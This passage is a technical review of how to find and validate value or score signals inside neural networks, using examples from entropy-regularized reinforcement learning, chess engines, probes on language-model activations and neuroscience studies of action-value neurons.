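subject to their adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference. This requires the expression in brackets to be the same for every action. The sum is an average of that expression, so it has the same value, which is by definition the best achievable value of the state, V(s). Hence Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) = V(s), or

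log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ). *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) extends this to sequences of actions by setting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Q and V then both include future entropy bonuses.

In the example with A1 and B1, a temperature of 1 gives V = log(e² + e¹) = 2.31. The log-probability of A1 is 2.0 − 2.31 = −0.31, or a probability of 73%. This V is higher than the 1.73 in the table because it includes an entropy bonus of 0.58. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that as the temperature approaches zero, V approaches the highest action value and the policy spreads its probability evenly over the best actions.

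The derivation goes from values to probabilities, but anyone can also run it backwards for any network with a softmax output. If we choose a temperature τ and define Q(s,a) as τz_a and V(s) as τ log Σ exp(z_a), the identity holds automatically, even for a network that repeats habits, copies a teacher or has random weights. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors game, the best policy plays paper twice as often as rock. At a temperature of 1, these definitions therefore give paper an action value 0.69 higher than rock's, although both have an expected return of zero.

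Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved how little a policy reveals. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with v as its state value:

f(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just τ times its log-probability, so the agent earns most for doing what it already does most often. Counting the unknowns gives the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Even complete knowledge of a policy does not determine which states are good.

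Some work on language models nevertheless treats logits as values. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) calls a pretrained model's logits an implicit Q-function because the model's softmax has the same form as the formula for the optimal policy. But a pretrained model learns its logits by predicting text, without any reward. The assumption may be useful for designing a training method, but it is not evidence that the model evaluates its next token.

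Training by reward changes the picture only partly. Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from a reference model, and *ShiQ* (2025) gives the optimal policy in that case as proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's policy and β the strength of the penalty. In logarithms,

log π(a|s) = log π_ref(a|s) + (q(s,a) − V(s)) / β.

A token can have a high logit just because the reference model used it often. Only the change in the logit from the reference model could be an action value, and only if training came close to the optimum.

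The identity becomes informative when the researcher fixes the reward in advance. Nachum and colleagues proved that if a policy and a set of state values satisfy

V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)

for every state and action, both are optimal for that reward. Consider a puzzle with a fixed number of moves, no discounting and a reward only at the end. Adding up the equation along a route shows that all routes between the same two positions must have the same total log-probability. A network that copies common moves would usually fail this test. Changing the environment helps as well. Cao and colleagues showed that policies for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Such tests establish what a policy is optimal for, though an optimal policy could still come from a network that computes no values.

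Lin and colleagues studied a chess position that allows a simple check of this kind. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, and no move can be worth more than checkmate. Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%, so its logits in this position are not accurate action values for chess. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on another square, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%, even though that pawn has no obvious bearing on the mate.

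### Three chess networks with three training targets

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of value directly as training targets in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million online chess games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the winning chances. Their largest dataset held 15.3 billion action values but only about 530 million state values, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. They used it to train transformers without any search program.

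The comparison used three smaller networks of 9 million parameters, trained on one million games. The action-value network takes a position and one move, and predicts the winning chances after that move. A program runs it once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. The state-value network takes only a position, so the program runs it on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The third network learned by behavioural cloning, which here means predicting Stockfish's best move. The program runs it once and plays the move with the highest probability.

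| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Kendall's τ | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's τ measures how closely the network's ranking of all legal moves agrees with Stockfish's, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Elo is the standard rating of playing strength, given here relative to the best-move network.

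Learning action values gave the best results and learning best moves the worst, but the action-value network had far more training data. One million games yield about 1.6 billion action values and only about 55 million state values or best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues retrained all three networks on 40 million examples each, the lead of action values over state values disappeared, and their lead over best moves fell from 492 Elo points to 252. Action values kept an advantage over state values only in ranking the full set of moves, a skill that learning action values indirectly trains.

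Ruoss and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap mainly to how much information the training examples contain. A best-move example identifies one good move but doesn't show how good it is or how the others compare. They suspected that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this. The best-move network's low Kendall's τ fits this explanation, since its training doesn't reward it for ordering the moves below the top one. Both value networks also use more computation, running about 30 times for each move they play, while the best-move network runs once.

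A network's training target determines what its output means, but not how the network computes it. The best-move network could compute action values in its middle layers, and the action-value network could add up the results of many separate rules.

### Playing by policy and playing by value

Leela and AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught chess program, each have a policy output and a value output, so the two can be compared within one system. Ruoss and colleagues had each program play without its usual search, either by taking the policy's top move or by using only the value output. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with a transformer built for Leela and one of Leela's older convolutional networks.

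| Network | Elo by policy | Elo by value | Puzzles by policy | Puzzles by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Leela (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Leela, convolutional (Monroe and colleagues) | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Leela, Chessformer (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

Playing by value was stronger than playing by policy in every case. Under the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero's 215-point lead means that playing by value would score about 78% against its own policy, and Leela's 126-point lead means about 67%. The ratings come from two separate tournaments, so the gaps within a row are more reliable than comparisons between the two studies.

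In all of these tests, value play used a program outside the network to make each legal move and run the network on each resulting position. Its strength therefore comes from a one-move search and is not evidence that the network carries out such a search in a single pass. If anything, the gap suggests that one pass of the policy does not fully reproduce the choices made by using the same system's value output to evaluate every resulting position. For the Chessformer network, Monroe and colleagues estimate that policy play takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move and value play takes 152 billion, assuming 20 legal moves.

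The newer work also shows that strong play does not require explicit action values. The Chessformer policy was rated 2374, above the 2299 of the largest action-value network from Ruoss and colleagues, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. It had learned to match how often a search program tried each move, rather than to predict only the best move. This fits the suspicion that a fuller training target would help, although the networks also differed in design and training data.

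In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve the Chessformer policy by self-play without search. After each move, they compared the value head's estimates for the new and old positions, and made the move more likely if the estimate had improved for the player who moved. The policy learned from the values of the positions its moves led to during training, but still chose each move in one pass. The best version raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. The largest gain in strength was about 17 Elo points, much less than the 92 points that separate policy play from value play in Monroe and colleagues' tournament.

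In the same study, when the original network failed a puzzle, its policy ranked the winning move second 71% of the time, so its ranking was often nearly correct even though its answer was wrong. A version tuned only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them but lost about 258 Elo points in games. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor measure of playing strength, and even weaker evidence of an accurate internal score.

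### Action values and prediction errors in a language model

A language model trained only to predict text has no value head, but it can learn from rewards that appear in its prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, investigated whether Llama 3 70B does this in the manner of Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of each action value and corrects it after every step, in proportion to the temporal difference error

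δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a).

The error is positive when the reward, plus the best the agent can expect from its new state, exceeds what it expected from the action.

In their main task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. The first step never earned a reward, so choosing well there required considering the later one. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random actions in the first seven episodes, and often learned the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near chance.

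Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices and compared them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729. A myopic version that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated past actions scored 5,745, worse than chance. Llama was therefore not just repeating past actions, but Q-learning fit its choices only modestly better than the myopic version did.

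The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, on each of Llama's 80 layers. Features that correlated with the Q-learning model's action values emerged gradually through the layers. The feature that best matched the temporal difference error was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner, while removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make it behave less like one. Forcing the layer 34 feature to a strongly negative value weakened the match between later features and the action values.

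These interventions show that the feature matters for the task. The evidence is weaker for what it encodes, because a control feature unrelated to the error may also be unrelated to the task. A stricter control would remove a feature that matters for the task but does not track the error.

The error is also weaker evidence of scores for each option than it seems. The term max Q(s′,b) is the value of the new state under the best policy, and Q(s,a) is the value of the action the agent took. An agent could therefore compute the error from a state value and a chosen value, without keeping a score for the action it rejected. The correlations with action values are more relevant, but they are also ambiguous in this task. The first step gives no reward and leads to a known state, so the value of going left is just the discounted value of the state on the left. To tell these signals apart, a researcher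 could state in the prompt that the rejected branch now gives a larger reward, though still less than the chosen one. An action value for that branch should then rise, while the chosen value should stay the same.

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards. Removing four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' temporal difference errors reduced its accuracy significantly, while removing control features had very little effect. But the values here belonged to the agents, and a model can represent what another agent expects to gain without using those values to make its own choices.

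The last task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of names generated by a random walk on a network of 15 points and predicted the next name. Temporal difference learning can also be used here to learn how often each point will be visited in the future, and its errors then measure how visits differ from what was expected. One of Llama's features correlated with these errors at 0.60, and removing the most strongly correlated feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. No point on the network was better than any other, so a feature can match a temporal difference error without recording how good anything is.

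## Finding a candidate score with probes and ruling out false positives

After deciding which kind of value to look for, a researcher has to find a signal in the network's activations that tracks it, usually with a probe. The main difficulty is that a probe can often predict an option's worth even if the network computes no score. A large network's activations carry so much information about the input that the probe can rely on the option's length, its wording or the difficulty of the problem.

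### The procedure

1. Define the target value without using the activations.
2. Choose the layer and the token position to read.
3. Set aside whole problems for testing.
4. Fit a simple probe, usually a linear one, on the remaining problems.
5. Compare its accuracy on the test problems with baselines that do not use the activations.

The probe's training target can come from the network's own choices, from an outside judge such as a chess engine, or from the outcome of each option. If it comes from the network's choices, it is hard to tell whether the probe has found a score or only a tendency to pick the option. Using outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes measure what is good for the task, which may not be what the network scores.

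A probe should read activations from before the choice, because only those can hold a score that influenced it. Trying many layers and reporting the best one can inflate the result, since some layers will do well by luck. Choosing the layer on a separate set of problems removes this bias. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness in language models, reports the highest accuracy across layers without using a separate set.

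*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes two errors that inflated earlier results on the same model. The first was to build several rows of data from each problem and split the rows at random, so that rows from the same problem ended up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by problem prevents this. The second was to test a pairwise probe only with the better answer in first place, so that a bias towards the first answer counted as accuracy. Kirin's corrected probe scores a pair as w·(h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are the activations for the two answers. Swapping the answers flips the score's sign, so the probe can't favour either position.

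### Comparing options within one situation

A probe tested across many problems can do well just by recognising the problem. Suppose a model tries an easy problem ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries a hard problem ten times and succeeds once. A probe that only recognises the problem gives every attempt at the easy problem one score and every attempt at the hard problem a lower one. The standard measure of a probe like this is AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The probe ranks 81 of them correctly and 1 wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same problem. Its AUROC is 0.90, even though it gives successes and failures on the same problem identical scores.

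Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, this is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Many experiments use one attempt per problem. Then λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC contains no comparison within a problem.

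The effect is large in real data. Published probes predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut reached 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 using a measure of difficulty that did not use the reasoning. A close reconstruction of one published probe that reads only the first few tokens of a solution scored 0.849 across problems after four tokens, but 0.496, which is chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem.

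*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict success before a model has written anything. At that point there are no alternative solutions to compare, so the signal is an estimate of success on the whole problem, which is a state value in the last section's terms.

Probes can still find some information under the stricter test. Kirin probed a small model during the first 48 tokens of its answers to logic questions, before it had stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC across questions was 0.758, but on a second set of questions, the model's confidence in its tokens plus simple facts about the question predicted success about as well. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. A separate language model that read only the text of the answers did about as well, which means much of this information was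 available in the text.

Comparing options within one situation is also the natural test for research on choice, because a signal that changes by the same amount for every option cannot rank them.

### A worked example: the value of the next token

Yang and colleagues, in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, applied this comparison to language models that reason through mathematics problems. At some point in a solution, several next tokens are plausible, and some lead to the correct answer more often than others. Let x be the text so far, or prefix, and t a candidate for the next token. The value v(x,t) is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct if it continues from x followed by t. If C(x) is the set of plausible candidates, the relative value is

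Δv(x,t) = v(x,t) − (1/|C(x)|) Σ v(x,t′), summed over all t′ in C(x).

If three candidates lead to correct answers 60%, 54% and 48% of the time, their mean is 54%, so their relative values are +6, 0 and −6 percentage points. Subtracting the mean removes the effects of the problem's difficulty and of anything that went right or wrong earlier in the solution.

The researchers chose problems that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, since the choice of candidate barely matters when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. They took one solution per problem and one position per solution, usually among the 5% of positions where the model was least certain of the next token. Every token with a probability of at least 1% there became a candidate, and the model wrote 128 continuations from each.

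| Model | Positions | Problems | Candidates | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (main dataset) | Most uncertain 5% | 500 | 2,715 | 347,520 |
| Qwen3-8B | Most uncertain 5% | 500 | 3,152 | 403,456 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Most uncertain 5% | 200 | 3,051 | 390,528 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Next 10% | 500 | 1,678 | 214,784 |

In the main dataset, the gap between the best and worst candidate at a prefix averaged 7.3 percentage points, but part of this is noise. At a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of 4.4 points, so five equally good candidates would show an average gap of about 10 points. The noise is smaller where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all candidates at a prefix were equally good, and in every one the candidates varied less than in the real data. The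 candidates therefore do differ, but the average true gap is probably smaller than 7.3 points.

The researchers added the candidate to the text, then used the activations at the candidate's position as the probe's input. They picked the k dimensions that correlated best with relative value in the training problems and fitted a linear model to them. They split the problems into five parts, tested the probe on each part in turn, and repeated this with ten different splits.

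Pairwise AUC, the main measure, is how often the probe correctly ranks two candidates at the same prefix. It covers only the 729 of 5,515 pairs whose estimated values differ by at least 8 points. Tier AUC measures how well the probe separates candidates more than 4 points above their prefix's mean from those more than 4 points below it. Regret is how much the success rate drops when the candidate the probe scores highest is chosen instead of the best one.

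| Score for each candidate (Qwen3-1.7B) | Pairwise AUC | Tier AUC | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 3.55 |
| Log-probability of the token | 50.9% | 51.6% | 3.46 |
| Probability rank | 52.4% | 51.8% | 3.46 |
| Probe on the token's embedding | 52.2% | 52.2% | 3.40 |
| Overall size of the layer 9 MLP output | 53.2% | 54.5% | 3.38 |
| Probe on the residual stream, layer 20, k = 32 | 56.6% | 57.0% | 3.39 |
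| Probe on attention output, layer 11, k = 32 | 56.8% | 53.2% | 3.35 |
| Probe on MLP output, layer 9, k = 4 | 58.7% | 56.3% | 3.23 |

The two main parts of each layer, attention and the MLP, add their outputs to the residual stream. The embedding is the vector that represents a token before the model combines it with any context.

The best probe beats every baseline, but only slightly. It reduces regret by only 9% compared with choosing at random. Noise in the estimated values limits the accuracy of even a perfect score, so the true signal may be stronger than it appears here.

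Searching for the best probe, by contrast, can inflate its score. For each type of activation, the researchers tried 28 layers and eight values of k, or 224 combinations, and the table shows the best one. Two controls, random dimensions and shuffled training values, scored about 50%, but the researchers ran them only on four combinations that had already done well. Repeating the whole search with shuffled training values would show how high the best of 224 probes can score by chance.

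The fourth dataset, which uses different positions in the same 500 solutions, offers a partial check because the researchers fixed the dimensions in advance. Two dimensions from layer 17 reached 57.3%, but the four dimensions from layer 9 most often chosen in the main dataset fell to 47.6%. The token's log-probability alone scored 54.9%. In the larger models, which the researchers searched separately, the best probes on MLP outputs reached 62.0% for Qwen3-8B and 62.3% for the Llama model, compared with embedding baselines of 55.1% and 52.6%. The results support a weak signal for candidate value but don't establish where it is.

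### Using the probe to choose tokens

Yang and colleagues then used a probe to guide Qwen3-1.7B as it wrote. They trained the probe on 400 problems and tested it on the other 100. After 4,000 tokens of ordinary generation, a program replaced up to 64 uncertain token choices, each with the candidate the probe scored highest. At 8,000 tokens, they had the model write 128 continuations to measure its chance of success.

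| How the program chose at uncertain positions | Correct answers | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.2% | +4.3 points (0.6 to 8.3) |
| Most probable candidate | 50.6% | +4.0 points (0.6 to 7.6) |
| Random candidate | 51.8% | +2.7 points (−0.8 to 6.2) |
| Candidate with the highest probe score | 54.5% | – |

Comparing the probe with random choice isolates the probe's contribution best, since both methods pick from the same candidates and ignore their probabilities. The difference between the two is not statistically significant. The probe's gain over ordinary sampling is better supported, and it also appeared in the 61 test problems that were not used to choose the probe.

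If the gain is real, the probe's signal is useful for predicting success, but the model itself may not use it. A program outside the model read the score and chose the token, and a separate classifier trained on the text might have guided the model just as well. Testing whether the model uses the signal requires intervening on its activations.

The timing is also evidence against the model using this signal to choose the token. The activations at the candidate's position exist only once the candidate is in the text, and in ordinary generation the model has already picked it by then. A candidate's value is the value of the situation it leads to, so the probe may be measuring how well the solution is going after the token, rather than a score that the model compared with the scores of other tokens.

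A variant of the probe avoids this problem by multiplying the activation at the end of the prefix, dimension by dimension, by the vector that the model uses to compute the candidate's logit. One such probe reached a pairwise AUC of 59.2%, so some information about candidate value may be available before the choice. But ranking candidates by the model's own log-probabilities at these positions reached only 50.9%, almost chance, so the model did not noticeably use this value to choose.

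### Features that merely go along with value

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out conditions that rule out trivial probe results. No function as simple as the probe should recover the same quantity from the network's input or from its output, and the output should depend on the representation. A researcher can test the first two conditions with baselines before any intervention.

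The input baseline shows whether a probe relies on features that merely correlate with value. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example. If a test of factual knowledge mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly from the year in the question. The paper adds obscure questions about the past, which the model also gets wrong, and compares the probe with a classifier that uses only features such as year, topic, length and keywords. The probe's accuracy is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the classifier's. For the same reason, Gilg and colleagues compared their preference probe with one trained on a separate text encoder.

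Some tokens may lead to better solutions on almost every problem, so a probe could learn a fixed value for each token without any information about the current problem. The embedding baseline in the token experiment measures how well token identity alone predicts solution quality.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the differences between scores can be calculated from the output, so a strict rule that the output must not reveal the score would reject a perfect evaluation function. If a probe does no better than the baseline of output probability, the experiment cannot separate score from policy. Changing the worth of the rejected option, as in the last section, can separate them.

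### Probes that do the work themselves

A powerful enough probe can compute the value on its own. For example, a probe that contained a chess engine could find the value of every move from a plain copy of the board. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing a label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

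| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorize almost any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

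A control task for chess would give each move name, such as "knight to f3", a fixed random value and test whether the probe predicts that value in new positions. This requires options that recur. If every option appears only once, a probe cannot predict random values for the test options, and holding options out already prevents memorization. The shuffled values in the token experiment were not a control task in this sense, because they did not give each token the same random value at every prefix.

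*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, although Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticized the idea in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that a probe should measure how much information a representation R holds about a target T. This quantity is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T|R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. Any probe gives a lower limit for it, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On their view, researchers should use the best probe they can find, and there is no difference between extracting the information and learning the task.

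Pimentel and colleagues point out that, by the same argument, a network's activations cannot contain more information about the target than its input does, because the network computes them from that input. A chess position determines the value of every legal move, so by this measure the board alone already contains all the values. The amount of information in the activations therefore cannot show whether the network has computed a score. To judge that, we need to consider how easily later layers could read the score, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

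Pimentel and colleagues propose an alternative to control tasks, which is to measure how much information the full activations add beyond a reduced version of them, such as the word's identity. For parts of speech, the activations of the language model BERT added information in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that this criterion and selectivity largely agree in practice. Selectivity can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method looked the least selective because it reached 74.5% on random labels, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

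### Signals that drift

Neuroscientists have met a further source of false positives. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. The researchers estimate the two action values, Q₁ and Q₂, from its past choices and rewards, and fit each neuron's activity on trial t as

activity(t) = β₀ + β₁Q₁(t) + β₂Q₂(t) + error.

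Researchers count a neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of β₁ and β₂ is statistically significant. Studies have found many such neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that neurons unrelated to the task pass this test. The test treats trials as independent, but action values change slowly as the animal learns, and many neurons' activity also drifts. Two slowly drifting quantities often rise or fall together by chance. A few hundred trials may contain only a handful of independent observations, so the test greatly overstates the significance of the match.

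| Neurons | Counted as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex, from an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, matched with values from unrelated simulations | 43% |
| Simulated, encoding the probability of choosing an action | 38% |

Chance would give just under 10%. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not help.

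The false positive in the last row has a different cause. The simulated animal learned by policy gradient and never computed an action value, but its choice probability still correlates with Q₁ and, in the opposite direction, with Q₂. Because the neurons are noisy, often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. The neuron then passes as an action-value neuron because the test wrongly counts a nonsignificant correlation as no correlation.

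Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed three remedies. The first compares how well a neuron's activity fits the action values from its own session with how well it fits those from other sessions. They applied this test to earlier recordings of 214 neurons in the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The standard test had classified 32% of these recordings as encoding action values. The new test classified 3.6%, when about 2% would be expected by chance. The new test also misses more real cases, detecting 29% of simulated action-value neurons compared with 42% for the standard test.

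The second remedy is to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a cue for each combination, and compare late activity with the true probabilities instead of the estimated values. This method detected 59% of simulated action-value neurons and wrongly flagged only 8.5% of drifting ones.

The third separates action values from policy using the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated if both probabilities have the same variance. A policy neuron's activity should correlate only with the difference, a state-value neuron's only with the sum, and an action-value neuron's with both. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed the tests for both correlations, compared with 5% of policy neurons.

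Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. When they simulated neurons with as much drift as their real ones, the standard test gave just over 10% false positives instead of the expected 5%, so drift was a smaller problem in their data. They then used four tests that allow for drift. Three found significant numbers of action-value neurons in every area of the rat brain they examined except one part of the striatum. The fourth, the comparison between sessions, found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas. Shin and colleagues think this test may be too strict for their data, because all their sessions followed a similar schedule, which made action values correlated across sessions.

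Shin and colleagues' answer to the policy objection is weaker. Among the neurons that responded to an action value, only 6% to 25%, depending on the area, followed both the sum and the difference of the action values. Noise could hide many true cases, but in several areas signals for the sum and the difference were stronger overall than signals for single actions. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas mix action values with policy and state value. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported that action values modulate a subset of neurons in the mouse striatum.

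Drift is less of a concern when a language model answers separate prompts, because its weights are fixed and nothing carries over between prompts. But within one long text, both the activations and the chance of success can change gradually, so a thousand tokens from one solution are not a thousand independent observations. Drift is also a concern when a model learns from rewards listed in its prompt, as Llama did in the experiments by Demircan and colleagues, because the estimated action values change with the position in the prompt. Comparing each run's activations with the action values from other runs would test for drift, provided the runs have different reward schedules.

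## Testing whether one score covers different kinds of option

A probe can pass all of these checks and still work only for the kind of option it was trained on. Researchers usually test for a shared scale by transfer, training a probe on one kind of option and using it to score another. They often report only a correlation, which can be perfect even when the scores are useless for comparing the two kinds.

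### Training on one kind and testing on another

1. Have the network choose between options within each kind and across kinds, and fit one set of utilities to all the choices.
2. Train the probe on options of kind A only.
3. Apply it to kind B with the same weights and the same constant term.
4. Within kind B, compare the scores with the utilities in level and spacing as well as in order.
5. Use the scores to predict choices between A options and B options.
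6. Repeat with the kinds swapped.

The first step needs choices between options of different kinds, because utilities are comparable only between options linked by choices. If the researcher fits A and B separately, there is no correct relative level for the probe to match.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Researchers often standardize activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Subtracting a separate mean from the B options' activations removes any difference in average activation between the kinds of option before the test begins.

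### Slope and offset

Let ŝ be the probe's score for an option and u its utility. Within kind B, the best straight-line fit between the two is

u = α + βŝ.

If the probe is accurate on A and has found a score on a shared scale, the offset α should be 0 and the slope β should be 1. The Pearson correlation (r), the usual measure of transfer, is the same for every offset and positive slope, so a high r doesn't show that the scale is shared. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperatures correlate perfectly, but someone who compared the numbers without their units would wrongly conclude that 50 °F is hotter than 30 °C.

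In the four-option example, a probe trained on the rule network's A options scores both B options 1.0 too high, so B1 gets 2.0 and B2 gets 1.5. The table compares the choice probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the scores with the choices of a network that decides by worth.

| Pair | Predicted from the probe | Choice by worth |
|---|---|---|
| A1 over A2 | 62% | 62% |
| B1 over B2 | 62% | 62% |
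| A1 over B1 | 50% | 73% |
| A1 over B2 | 62% | 82% |
| A2 over B1 | 38% | 62% |
| A2 over B2 | 50% | 73% |

The probe is exactly right on pairs of the same kind but off by 1.0 in log-odds on every pair of different kinds. It gives B1 a 62% chance of beating A2, when the correct figure is 38%. If the rule network follows its ranking 95% of the time, it picks B1 over A2 5% of the time.

Choices between two B options can reveal a wrong slope, because it makes the predicted probabilities too extreme or too close to even. A wrong offset cancels out of these comparisons, so only choices between a B option and an option of another kind can reveal it.

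Poor transfer does not rule out a shared scale, since a probe trained on A may rely on features that accompany the score only in A. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found an example with probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so there was a common direction that the narrower probes had missed.

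A better test of a shared scale is to train the probe on many kinds of option and test it on a kind held out of training. In the four-option example, a probe trained on every kind at once recovers every worth by adding the label and the size, so its success is not good evidence of a shared scale.

### When the ranking transfers but the scale does not

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a language model starts writing, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. They translated 3,000 English problems into nine other languages and applied the English-trained probes unchanged. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's AUROC in the other languages averaged 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language.

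The scores themselves were much less reliable. Predicted and actual success rates differed by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 for the same-language probes. The model solved 72% of the problems in English but only 15% in Swahili, and the English-trained probe's scores did not change enough to match that gap.

The errors mattered when Paganelli and colleagues used such probes to decide which of eight model configurations should attempt each problem, since this requires comparing scores from different probes. Choosing the configuration with the highest score from the English-trained probes solved 80.8% of problems, fewer than the 85.9% solved by always using the strongest configuration. Correcting each probe's slope and offset with data from all ten languages raised the 80.8% to 85.0%, although it didn't change how each probe ranked the problems. Probes trained on all ten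 languages reached 86.6%, partly because they also ranked the problems better.

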